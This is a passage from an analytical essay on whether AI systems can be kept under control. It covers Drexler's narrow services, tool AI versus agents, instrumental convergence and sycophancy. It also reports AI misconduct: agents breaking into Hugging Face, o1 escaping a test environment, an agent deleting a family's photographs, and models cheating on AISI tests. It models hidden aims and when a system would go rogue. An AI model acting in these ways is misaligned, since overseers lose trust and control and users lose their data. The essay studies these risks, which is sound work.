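Commercial pressure might push a company to release an AI system that it would rather have kept back. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer over decades of competition, which they attribute to strict regulation, liability for accidents and customers who wanted safety. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, for example, led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because nobody can list all the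 ways a general-purpose system can fail, whereas engineers know the main ones for a reactor. The comparison also depends on customers recognizing failures. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a user may never find out that an AI assistant gave her bad advice.

Boudry and Friederich accept that Hendrycks would be right under some conditions. AI systems might "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. Someone might also start such a contest, deliberately or by accident. Domestic animals' dependence on their keepers makes them somewhat less likely to go feral. Several of Trut's foxes escaped and all of them came back, probably because they could not have survived elsewhere. An escaped program would need computers to run on, but it could find them in many places.

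People could also lose control of selection if AI systems came to design their own successors. That selection would be planned, and Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect it to favour selfishness as blind selection does. Their argument answers Hendrycks, but it does not show that the systems would choose successors that serve people.

### How far the comparison holds

One obvious difference between models and animals is that models are copied. A fault in one dog usually affects one household, but a fault in a model is present in every copy. Suppose a model does something destructive in one out of every million tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 99% chance of never seeing the fault, but if customers give the model ten million tasks a day, the fault will appear about ten times daily. However, the developer can correct every copy at once after a single report,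 whereas each new puppy has to be trained from the beginning. Copying therefore helps the developer when a fault is mild and people report it, but does more harm when the first few cases are already disastrous.

Models also change faster than animals. The foxes bred once a year, which gave the staff months to observe each generation before choosing the parents of the next. A company may replace a model within months, and people who have learned what to expect from the old one cannot be sure the new one will behave the same way. The best reply is that speed also helps developers. They can put one model through more trials in a day than the fox team could run in a year, and unlike breeders, they can go back to an earlier version if a change turns out badly. But the trials are useful only to the extent that they resemble the work the model will do, and nobody knows all the work a general-purpose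 agent will do.

People learn to trust a dog largely by living with it. They see it with children, strangers and other dogs, and they notice when its temper changes. Agents often work while nobody is watching, and some work in large groups, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. Unlike a dog, however, software can keep a complete record of its actions, so a developer can later reconstruct what an agent did at each step. Someone, or some other program, has to examine that record, whereas a household notices a bite without setting up any monitoring.

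A more troubling difference is that an advanced AI system, unlike a fox pup, might work out what is being scored and hide its real aims until the selection is over. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide selfish aims only if it already had them, so the objection assumes the selfishness that Hendrycks was trying to explain. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to trust a particular system, because an unwanted aim could come from the training data or a badly chosen reward, without natural selection. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their argument does not rule out other catastrophes caused by deception.

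A system can also please its selector without any hidden aim. If raters prefer answers that sound confident, training will favour confident answers, including wrong ones. Similarly, a dog that has learned to obey a rule only in its owner's presence may leave the roast alone while she is in the kitchen and eat it when she goes out. She finds out because the roast is gone. Developers can likewise judge a model by its results as well as by the impression it makes, and they can set harder tests when the old ones no longer distinguish between models, as Trut's team did when it added the elite class. These checks work less well when bad results are hard to detect, as with an error deep in a long report or a model that recognizes a test and behaves differently elsewhere.

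Finally, the harm a dog can do is limited. A badly trained dog can injure people and livestock, but it cannot empty a bank account or act in a thousand places at once, so people can live with imperfectly trained animals. In principle, people can limit what an AI agent can do just as firmly by restricting its permissions. This fits Müller's advice to be more cautious with more autonomous agents, and the practice of keeping a dangerous dog behind a fence.

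## The view that narrow systems are enough

Restricting a general-purpose agent's permissions leaves its abilities intact, so safety depends on the restrictions holding. People could instead build systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or that can use them for only one kind of task. On this view, many such systems working together could provide nearly everything people want from AI, and nobody would need a general agent.

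### Services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the fullest case for this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. Companies mostly sold AI as services, such as translation, image recognition and search. He thought they could keep adding services until these covered every task people wanted done, including developing new services. A customer would describe a new need, and development services would suggest a design, ask about anything unclear, build and test the system, and monitor it in use. The finished system would not contain the services that built it and would stay the same between upgrades, so developers could test it at length before release.

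In his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* of the report, Scott Alexander compared this with the history of physical machines. The human body can run, lift and fight, but people built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines.

Drexler's services perform narrow tasks but may have broad knowledge. His main example is translation, a task that ends once the text is translated. A translator works better if it knows some chemistry, history and psychology, so he would train it on as much text as possible. He argued that training for quality and efficiency would lead the system to use this knowledge only for translation, because any other computation would take time without improving the result. He wrote that well-optimized components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Developers would not need to define translation formally, because the training examples and scores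 define it implicitly.

The argument from efficiency is incomplete, because training tends to remove wasted effort but keeps whatever raises the score. A translator scored on customers' ratings might learn to soften insults that the customer needed to see. It would also still contain information about poisons, because someone may want a toxicology textbook translated. The translator is fairly safe because it can only return text, and that limit doesn't depend on how efficient the training was.

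### Predicting what people would approve

Planning is harder to confine than translation, because a plan can affect people in ways that its user never thought to mention. Drexler therefore proposed a separate approval model, which would predict which actions and outcomes people would approve of, object to or disagree about. Developers would train it on records of people reacting to one another's conduct, including news, fiction, court records and advice columns. They would also invite the public to find its mistakes, and train it on those. Other systems could consult the model before acting, and developers could test it separately from those systems.

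Suppose a town wants to cut the cost of its buses by a tenth. An arrangement like the one Drexler sketched for engineering design would work as follows:

1. An official describes the aim in ordinary language. A conversational service turns her description into a budget and a list of constraints, and asks whether school routes may change.
2. A planning service generates thousands of timetables and simulates them. It discards any timetable that another one beats on some measure and at least equals on the rest. Three remain.
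3. The approval model receives a description of what each timetable would do. The first saves the most money but ends the evening service from the hospital, and the model predicts strong objections. The second adds six minutes to most journeys, which should cause mild annoyance. The third moves a school stop across a main road, and the model predicts that people would disagree about it, so it marks the plan for closer attention.
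4. The official sees the plans with their costs and predicted objections. She can choose one, ask for others or keep the old timetable. The planning service has no power to change a bus route.

Nobody had to tell the planner that people care about getting home from hospital. But the approval model can judge only the effects described to it, and Drexler acknowledged that it might miss consequences nobody had predicted. If the simulation leaves out the cleaners who use a stop at five in the morning, the model cannot flag the harm to them. Claude Cowork's deletion of the Davidovs' photographs may have been an error of this kind, since an approval model would have little reason to reject deleting a folder described as empty.

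The official's choice is also worth little if the planner can manipulate her. Drexler pointed out that an adviser rewarded for results has a reason to manipulate. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if the official adopts it and nothing if she doesn't, and an honest description gives it a 50% chance of adoption. The adviser's expected score is 5. If exaggeration raises the chance to 90%, the score rises to 9. In general, this adviser maximizes P × V, where P is the probability of acceptance and V is the value of the plan once adopted. Drexler proposed scoring advisers on V alone. Both descriptions then score 10, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. This requires a trustworthy estimate of V, even for plans nobody has carried out. Drexler also conceded that competition could undermine the remedy, because customers may prefer the more seductive adviser.

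He expected people to hand over decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence and financial trading, but to keep strategic decisions for themselves. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader usually has time to choose among them. But most decisions in an ordinary job are neither split-second nor strategic, and someone who has to approve several hundred of them a day will probably stop reading them.

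### Metering what a system learns

In an earlier report, *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed limiting what a system knows as well as what it does. The method is directly relevant to training data too large for people to review, because it controls a system's knowledge without requiring anyone to interpret the system's internal workings.

The proposal assumes that developers already have an AI system that can improve other AI systems, but don't understand how it works. The developers first direct this system to build the smallest program that can still learn a wide range of subjects when taught. Size here means minimum description length (MDL), a measure of how compactly something can be specified. The smallest program should leave out vocabulary and facts, since they take up space and a learner can acquire them later. Infants show that this is possible, since they are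 born knowing no words but can learn any language.

Developers then teach separate copies of this program from selected and audited material, perhaps mathematics for one and aerodynamics for another. Drexler calls this "knowledge metering." Developers can shrink each resulting specialist a second time, which can remove its ability to learn more. They can also start every task from the same saved state, so that no information carries over from one task to the next. Finally, they connect the specialists into a system that can do more than any of them alone.

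Metering could make the reading manageable. A thousand textbooks of 200,000 words each would take 20 full-time readers about four months. At the same speed, Olmo 3's pretraining corpus would take them roughly 7,000 years.

Metering offers assurance that a specialist lacks certain information. A specialist cannot use information that it never received and cannot infer, and some inferences are clearly impossible, such as working out the vocabulary of Chinese from a mathematics course. But Drexler thought it might be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from samples of everyday knowledge. He also warned that these techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because people could combine safe specialists into a system with effectively unlimited abilities.

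Metering suits a theorem prover much better than a system that has to deal with people. The approval model in Drexler's 2019 report needs a vast range of human writing, so nobody could audit its training data in this way. His 2015 design confines language to an interface trained on the terms of one trade, but that training would not cover why hospital visitors mind losing their bus. A system that combined the two designs could train most of its components on audited material, but the component that represents people's wishes would still have been trained on text nobody had read. The combined system would be better than one unaudited model that does everything, because the approval model cannot carry out a plan, though its mistakes would still affect every plan it scored.

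### Which abilities to leave out

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would restrict systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as this combination and argues that the danger comes from having all three at or above the level of the most capable people. A driverless car has autonomy and skill but does a single job, while a chatbot that waits for its user after every answer may have broad knowledge but little autonomy. Aguirre would develop systems like these, which he calls "Tool AI", and make them as capable as people can control. He would therefore allow a general system if people supervise it closely, which a strict advocate of narrow systems would not. But autonomy is easy to add. A short program can turn a chatbot into an agent, without changing the model, by feeding its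 answers back to it and carrying out its suggestions.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and his colleagues proposed in 2025 to build AI without agency. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with an explicit estimate of its uncertainty. The system could also serve as a guardrail for an agent made by someone else, by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high. Later that year Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. Like an approval model, the guardrail would predict how people would feel about an action, but it would also predict the action's effects, so it might catch unforeseen consequences that an approval model misses. It would need very broad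 knowledge of the world to do this for every kind of action.

Bounded AI, a proposal from the same year, starts from the area in which a system will work. The system's designers would specify how large its effects may be inside and outside that area, and how reliably people can interrupt them in each case. The larger or less certain the possible effects, the stronger the assurance of interruption must be. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, already fits this description because it is very useful to biologists and could not cause a global catastrophe by itself. The proposal rules out some ambitious uses, in areas that people understand too poorly to set bounds and where mistakes could be disastrous, such as fully automated research into AI safety. It also has trouble wherever the helpful and harmful abilities are nearly the same, as they often are in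 medicine and software engineering.

### General knowledge and hidden agents

These proposals mostly move the need for general knowledge into particular components rather than removing it. If respecting people's wishes is AI-complete, then so is predicting what they will approve of in an unrestricted range of situations. Drexler thought the criteria for approval might be fairly simple for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. Alexander raised the related problem that people planning the defence against a nuclear attack have few past cases to learn from, so they rely on common sense drawn from many other subjects. Drexler accepts that some services will need broad models of the world and the ability to reason across subjects, but maintains that these services need not be agents.

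Drexler's subtitle describes comprehensive services "as General Intelligence", and he says that the services together would cover everything an AGI could do. If he is right, people can have general intelligence without putting it all in one agent with open-ended goals, but he does not show that they can have all its benefits without general intelligence. It is plausible that narrow systems are enough for predicting protein shapes, proving theorems and translating, where someone can check or limit the output. It is much less plausible that they are enough for an assistant that must work out what a stranger means.

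Separate services may also combine into something that behaves like an agent. If the town connected its bus planner to the timetable system and returned the ticket revenue to the planner as a score, the combined system would pursue revenue continuously, though no component was given that job. It might start dropping passengers who are expensive to serve because doing so raises the score. Drexler recognized this risk and wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. His main safeguard is to have independently built systems criticize one another's proposals, without shared memory that would let them collude. This should work better among specialists with different training than among copies of one model, which are likely to miss the same problems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did cooperate, but they were already general agents, so we can infer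 little from the incident about how bounded specialists would behave.

### Whether people will settle for tools

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, thinks tools will lose to agents even if tools are safer. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that systems which only compute, and leave people to approve and carry out every action, will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than systems that act for themselves. He reasons that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, so a system that can act and learn from the results has an advantage on any of them. Alexander suggests that because people decide which books to read, whose advice to seek and which part of a problem to tackle first, a system that makes such choices may outperform one that has to work with whatever it receives. The bus planner would do better if it could request passenger counts, and better still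 if it could try out a timetable for a week, and each step would be a small and reasonable extension of its powers.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that an AI planner looking for the best use of its controller's resources may find that it is one of them. For example, the cheapest timetable might be one that the planning service adjusts every hour. The official could refuse this plan, but it might be better by her own measures.

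Drexler argued that agents "offer no compelling value", but he meant agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals. He expected people to want agents for bounded tasks, and counted those as services. Branwen's argument needs only systems that act without approval at each step, so both could be right. The market has favoured Branwen on that narrower point. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies are making their systems more agentic because customers want it. The page also claims that training for effectiveness makes systems behave more like agents whether or not developers intend it. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of a test environment to fix a broken test. The model crossed a boundary that a bounded system is supposed to stay within, but this is weak evidence that it had aims of its own,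 because it was apparently still working on the task its testers had given it.

Branwen's other claim, that acting makes a system more intelligent, is less clear. Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text, without choosing the text or trying anything out. Developers could therefore keep a large predictive model as a tool and build limited agents around it, though commercial pressure would still push them to loosen the agents' limits.

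Aguirre does not expect companies to resist that pressure, since he thinks they are racing to replace human labour. He proposes that governments cap the computation used to train and run AI systems, partly through security features in specialized chips, which only a handful of companies make. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from it. A cap on computation applies equally to a large protein model and a general agent of the same size, so favouring tools would depend largely on the liability rules.

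### Drexler's picture and the agents of 2026

Drexler reassessed his report in 2023, after GPT-4 appeared. He thought its abstract picture still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had surprised him. He had imagined specialized systems for specialized services, whereas one language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions, and developers could adapt it to each role. He also thought approval models had arrived, because language models can predict how people would judge an action. But he conceded that language models had weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complex to be practical, and that general agents seemed easier to build than he had thought. He now expected people to build them, though he still saw no good reason to. He added that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could readily play the part of a dangerous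 agent.

The general-purpose agents that companies sell in 2026 keep parts of Drexler's design, such as pauses for the user's decision and separate software for permissions. They depart from it most by having one model do most of the work that he divided among several services. In an agent such as Claude Cowork, the same model interprets the request, plans the steps, assesses whether the user would mind and issues the commands. Its mistakes can therefore carry over from one step to the next. If it mistakes a full folder for an empty one, the same error will affect how it assesses whether deleting the folder is acceptable.

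The person's role has shrunk as well. Drexler's official sees a complete plan before anything happens, whereas Nick Davidov never reviewed the command that deleted the photographs. Users can regain much of that role by giving an agent read-only access to their files and asking it to list proposed changes. They then have to check the list and make the changes themselves, work that most people buy an agent to avoid.

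## The view that general intelligence makes control harder

A program with a short list of functions can go wrong only in ways that those functions allow, whereas a general-purpose agent can combine its abilities in ways that its developers never considered. This makes the agent useful but hard to constrain. *Beyond Alignment* compares general AI to stem cells, which can turn into almost any kind of cell and are less predictable for that reason. On this view, general intelligence can make domestication harder because the abilities that let a system work out what people want also let it find ways around their rules.

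### Intelligence and goals

The view draws on Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence and goals can be combined freely. Melanie Mitchell doubts this. If the thesis is right, a very good planner could use its skill to cure malaria or to cover the country in car parks.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) infers that, if the thesis is correct, people should expect no correlation between a machine's intelligence and its alignment. But compatible traits can still be correlated, as hair colour and eye colour are because of how people inherit them, even though any hair colour can occur with any eye colour. Intelligence and alignment could likewise increase together if the same training produces both. One participant in the dialogue *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* came to roughly this view. Systems such as AlphaZero, which plays board games at a superhuman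 level, had persuaded the speaker that a system can have strategic ability without moral ability. The speaker still thinks so, but now believes that the most efficient way to gain strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts, and that this makes alignment much easier.

Orthogonality alone would imply that greater intelligence makes control neither harder nor easier. The claim that it makes control harder also depends on instrumental convergence, a thesis that Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both defend. They predict that an AGI would seek to preserve itself, improve itself and acquire resources, because these help with almost any goal. For example, an agent cannot keep a desktop tidy after someone has switched it off. A general planner might act on that fact by resisting shutdown, which a simple sorting script cannot do.

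*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers will always miss their intended goal to some extent, because no formal objective captures everything they intend and training never achieves the objective exactly. Under strong optimization, these gaps can lead to the failures described by Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good guide once a system pursues it as a target. Suppose developers score a tidying program by how few files remain on the desktop. A weak program moves some files into folders, which improves both the score and the desktop, but a stronger one may discover that deleting everything earns the highest score. The paper maintains that nobody can tell in advance where further optimization will start to do harm, and therefore calls for a limit on it. The argument establishes that some error is inevitable, but how much error people can tolerate depends on what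 the system is for.

### Knowing without caring

Suppose developers tell a very capable system to maximize human pleasure, and it plans to put everyone on a drip of pleasure-inducing drugs. One objection is that a system clever enough to carry out this plan would also understand that nobody wanted it. Richard Loosemore, a scientist at Wells College, dismissed such scenarios as logically incoherent. He thought the system would most likely notice the contradiction in its design and modify itself to be safe.

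The usual answer, now a slogan, is that "the genie knows, but doesn't care". A superintelligent system would understand what its developers meant, perhaps better than they did, but it would use that understanding to pursue the goals it already had, and would see no contradiction in doing so. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) includes an exchange in which someone looking for water in a refrigerator is told that there is some "in the cells of the eggplant". The speaker may have misunderstood the question, or may have understood it perfectly and chosen to be annoying. Better knowledge of language would prevent only the misunderstanding.

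Developers cannot simply instruct the system to do what they mean, because they have to set its goals while it is still too simple to understand that instruction. They must express it in a cruder form instead. If that form is slightly wrong, the system will follow it anyway, and will have no reason to switch when it later becomes able to understand what they meant.

This reasoning originally concerned systems with hand-written goals that would then improve themselves. Language models, by contrast, learn what words such as "honest" and "helpful" mean during pretraining, before post-training shapes their conduct, so developers can train them towards concepts they already have. A model may still know a rule without being motivated to follow it, and the OpenAI agent that described its own attack as "arguably unauthorized" may be an example. However, the argument no longer gives much reason to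 expect this by default.

### Minai's bounded alignment

Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that general agents will develop values of their own as they act in a complicated world. This would explain where unwanted goals come from, which the gap between knowing and caring doesn't. He says safety requires obedience, honesty, reliability and transparency, among other attributes, while useful work in the real world requires a different set, including autonomy, self-motivation, imagination, versatility and lifelong learning. He thinks even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need all of the second set, because otherwise it would keep making bad choices or asking for approval. But an agent that can imagine things that aren't true can also deceive, and one that acts without continuous guidance can disobey.

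Minai sees an agent's values as biases that affect everything it does, including what it notices, what drives it and which actions it sees as available. Developers cannot specify these values in advance, because they emerge as the agent interacts with its environment and can change as it learns. For example, an AI nursing attendant might learn that residents settle faster when it agrees with them, and gradually come to prioritize keeping them calm over telling them the truth. Minai also cites Mazeika and colleagues, who found that language models converge on coherent systems of values as they get larger, and that these systems sometimes rank AIs above people.

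Part of his conclusion follows from his definitions. He defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment "on its own behalf" in almost any situation, so a system that could do every human job but had no interests of its own would not qualify. His argument is strongest for agents that resemble animals, and it doesn't prove that broad competence requires such agents. Companies already sell useful general-purpose agents that stop to ask for approval, although he would count stopping to ask as a serious handicap.

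Minai expects "bounded alignment" instead of full alignment. The term is an analogy with bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and information settle for good enough decisions. A boundedly aligned agent behaves acceptably almost all the time towards almost everyone it affects. This is the standard people apply to well-behaved humans and trained animals.

He doubts that current methods can reliably reach even this standard. Developers train a base model on huge amounts of data and then try to civilize it. He compares this to civilizing an adult who was raised by wolves but already has vast knowledge. He would instead teach ethical principles from the start and in stages, as people teach children. He would also build in features that limit or expose misalignment before it becomes dangerous, and make agents similar enough to living things that people and agents could understand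 each other.

Like Luise Müller, Minai compares AI with animals, but he expects people to have much less control over it than she does. He imagines millions or billions of independent agents in the physical world and online, and thinks kill switches would be futile. His standard is less reassuring than it sounds, because he also says an AGI could easily copy its mind and might outthink the people trying to restrain it.

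*General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment* makes a more abstract case. It summarizes *The Pursuit of General Intelligence and the Limits of Robust Alignment*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. The summary describes divergence from human norms as "a logical consequence" of the ability to explore, adapt and develop goals, and recommends watching for early signs of misalignment and preparing for long-term coexistence. A 2025 preprint, *The General Constraining Arguments of Artificial General Intelligence*, is more cautious. It argues that systems approaching general intelligence will at some stage be able to form their own views and objectives, so nobody can rule out that they will escape control. The cautious version is easier to defend, because adults can also form their own goals, and many keep much of what their upbringing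 taught them.

### General intelligence as a threshold

Thane Ruthenis argued in 2023, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, that AI systems will not become harder to control gradually, so developers will not be able to learn from each generation and adjust. He thinks a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, much as a programming language either is or is not Turing-complete, meaning able to express any possible computation. He defines general intelligence as the ability to form new concepts for an unfamiliar situation and make plans with them. A system without it has to rely on problem-solving routines it has already learned.

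Ruthenis thought the language models of the time were not generally intelligent. If someone tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and gives it a sum that includes the word, the model can use the word as a variable. In his view, the model is only filling a blank in a routine for equations. A model with enough routines, some of them very abstract, could handle almost any request and look generally intelligent without being so.

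On this account, post-training teaches a model good routines, but these may no longer govern its behavior once it can invent new routines. Suppose a model has learned never to delete family photographs. After crossing the threshold, it might free up disk space by replacing each photograph with a written description from which it could generate a similar picture. Its habit of not deleting photographs doesn't cover replacing them. Ruthenis expects other safeguards to fail for the same reason. Tools that search a model's internals for known signs of deception would miss new methods of deceiving, and a system could rebuild a dangerous ability that developers had removed.

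He concedes that a newly general system might be weak for a while. But its old routines would still produce most of its behaviour, so developers who tested it would learn mainly about those routines.

The comparison with Turing-completeness supports this argument less than it seems to. Ordinary computers met that standard decades ago, and what they could do afterwards depended on their speed, memory and programs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also deny that general intelligence is a unified capacity. If they are right, there may be no single threshold at which an AI becomes generally intelligent.

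Ruthenis thinks nearly all humans have general intelligence, yet no individual can take over the world, which is another difficulty for his view. He replies in the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* that the brain has limited computing power and people cannot freely rewrite their instincts. He sees no reason for an AI to stall at the same limits. But if so, the danger depends on an AI's resources and permissions as well as on the threshold, and developers can increase resources and permissions gradually.

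The claim is also hard to test. Ruthenis points out that a model that masters a new game may just be combining strategies from games it knows. By that reasoning, even GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 would not show whether it had crossed the threshold.

### Whether good conduct carries over

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects present success to carry over at least in part. He wrote the essay in 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic, as a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training gives AI systems a tangle of alien drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would take over and create a world worthless to people. Carlsmith finds the alien drives plausible but thinks a system could have them and still be safe.

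How precise a system's motives must be depends on what developers want it to do. If it is going to reshape the whole future according to its values, a small error in those values might be ruinous. Carlsmith would instead aim for systems that follow instructions and reject "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown. He compares this to recognizing cats in photographs. Image classifiers can do this reliably even though they can be fooled by altered pictures that would not fool a person. They only need to be right about the pictures they actually receive. Producing the most catlike image possible would be harder, because it would exaggerate any flaw in the system's concept of a cat.

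Carlsmith makes the same point with an invented motive called "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. A schmonest system is dangerous only if one of those cases arises in practice and leads to something like an attempt to seize power. He adds that anyone who treats models' strange failures as evidence of danger should also give weight to their good behavior in unfamiliar situations.

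His account also shows how a system could start to misbehave as it becomes more capable, even if its motives stay the same. Whether it goes rogue depends on how much it wants what it could gain, how averse it is to the means and to failure, and how satisfied it is with the permitted options. Suppose a system values obeying at 0, going rogue successfully at 10 and failing at −20, and its aversion to the means subtracts 5 whether or not it succeeds. With a 50% chance of success, going rogue is worth 5 − 10 − 5 = −10, so the system obeys. If greater ability makes success certain, going rogue is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the system breaks the rules. If its aversion subtracted 15 instead, going rogue would be worth −5 even with certain success, and the system would still obey.

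Developers can therefore restrict the system's opportunities, strengthen its aversion, or both. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this for systems of intermediate ability, which could then help make their successors safe. He concedes that a capable planner may find a harmful route that its aversion doesn't cover, as in the example of the photographs, and that a system might behave well in tests to mislead its developers. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in a system smarter than people.

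He also questions whether systems must suddenly face unfamiliar situations. Developers could raise a system's abilities while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it at that level before giving it more freedom. This would answer much of Ruthenis's argument if developers can keep a system contained after it crosses any threshold, but Ruthenis expects the system to outpace their efforts by then.

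### What each view predicts

The "understanding first" view and the view that generality hinders control both predict that better models will make fewer simple mistakes about what people mean. They differ on cases where a model understands a rule and could gain by breaking it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that alignment concerns what systems must not do as well as what they can do, so average performance on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to these cases.

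| As models become more capable | If lack of understanding is the main obstacle | If generality makes control harder |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes about what a request means | Become rarer | Become rarer |
| Violations of rules that the model can explain correctly | Become rarer too | Persist or become more common |
| Conduct when breaking a rule would pay and nobody is likely to notice | Improves along with other conduct | Gets worse as opportunities grow |
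| Ways around restrictions | Mostly accidents | More inventive and deliberate |

The predictions in the middle column are based on the assumption that more capable systems understand more. Gary Marcus would deny this of language models, so continued violations would not contradict his view. Ruthenis expects a sudden break at the threshold, so steady improvement before then would not be evidence against his view. Such improvement would support Carlsmith's more limited hope, especially if it extended to situations unlike those in training.

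A single failure rate can hide a rise in knowing violations. Suppose an older model goes against its users' wishes in 50 of 1,000 tasks, 45 times because it misunderstood them and 5 times because it knowingly broke a rule. Its successor does so in 12 of 1,000 tasks, but 8 of those are knowing violations. The failure rate has fallen by about three-quarters even though knowing violations have risen by more than half.

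## Whether more capable systems respect people's wishes better

A model can correctly identify what people want and still act against it. It can also handle everyday requests well but break a rule on the rare occasion when the rule keeps it from finishing a task. Researchers have tested these things separately. More capable models are clearly better at identifying what people want. The results on conduct are mixed, and some of the most capable models of 2026 went beyond their instructions more often than less capable ones in the same test.

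### Moral knowledge

*Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* compared GPT-3.5 with its successor GPT-4 in mid-2023, using the Moral Competence Test. The test presents two dilemmas with arguments on both sides. Its score, the C-index, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far someone rates the arguments by their moral quality, whichever side the arguments support. Over 100 runs of the test, GPT-4 averaged 29.0 and GPT-3.5 averaged 19.3, but each model's scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a random GPT-3.5 run would have scored higher than a random GPT-4 run about a quarter of the time.

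Other researchers asked the public to judge. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed a representative sample of 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without saying which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's higher on almost every quality, including trustworthiness. When then asked to identify the machine's answers, they did better than chance. In 2025, Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated advice from a later model, GPT-4o, slightly higher than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column.

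These studies measured how readers rated the advice, and fluent writing may explain part of the result. The studies also presented the questions as moral questions and wrote out the relevant facts. An agent carrying out a task has to recognize for itself that a moral question has come up. A model that outscored a newspaper's ethicist could still delete a family's photographs because it mistook their folder for an empty one.

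### Which safety scores rise with capability

Developers often report higher scores on safety tests as evidence that a new model is safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how much of this improvement was just a by-product of greater capability. They collected 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, including one descended from the Winograd schemas. They then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of those results that best separated the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

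Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that they are reversed, with the most capable model the least safe. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They treated anything below 40% as low.

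| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | People vote for it over an anonymous rival | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
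| CrowS-Pairs | It avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The tests near the top mostly reward knowing the right answer or pleasing a reader, which a more capable model can do better without any work on safety. Ren and colleagues call presenting such a gain as progress on safety "safetywashing". The last two tests measure what a model tends to do, and the more capable models did worse on them. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference between knowledge and tendencies may explain the pattern, but they warn against assuming the pattern will hold for any new test without measuring.

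In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the correlation between test scores and capability depended heavily on the test's wording. BBQ is a test of social bias whose questions come in two versions. In the first, the text contains the answer, so the question mainly tests reading, and scores had a correlation of 76.8% with capability. In the second, the text leaves the answer open, so the question tests whether a model avoids filling the gap with a stereotype, and the correlation was −37.3%. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had nevertheless reported scores on the first version as a measure of safety.

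The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They reflect how the models rank, not how far apart they are, and the models' scores on MACHIAVELLI differed little. Sycophancy also takes some skill, because a model has to work out what the user thinks before it can agree. Human raters rewarding agreement during post-training, the usual explanation for sycophancy, cannot be the whole cause, because Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation, −65.6%, among base models, which had not been through post-training. All the models they tested are now at least two generations old.

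Later results do not continue the trend in any simple way. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where models sometimes took shortcuts or broke the rules. The Decoder gives the rates for five models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and its Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had withheld from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws, in 7.8%. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 475 runs. If the other models had about as many, the differences among OpenAI's three models are small enough to be chance. So cheating neither grew nor clearly declined as the models improved.

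### Developers' own rules

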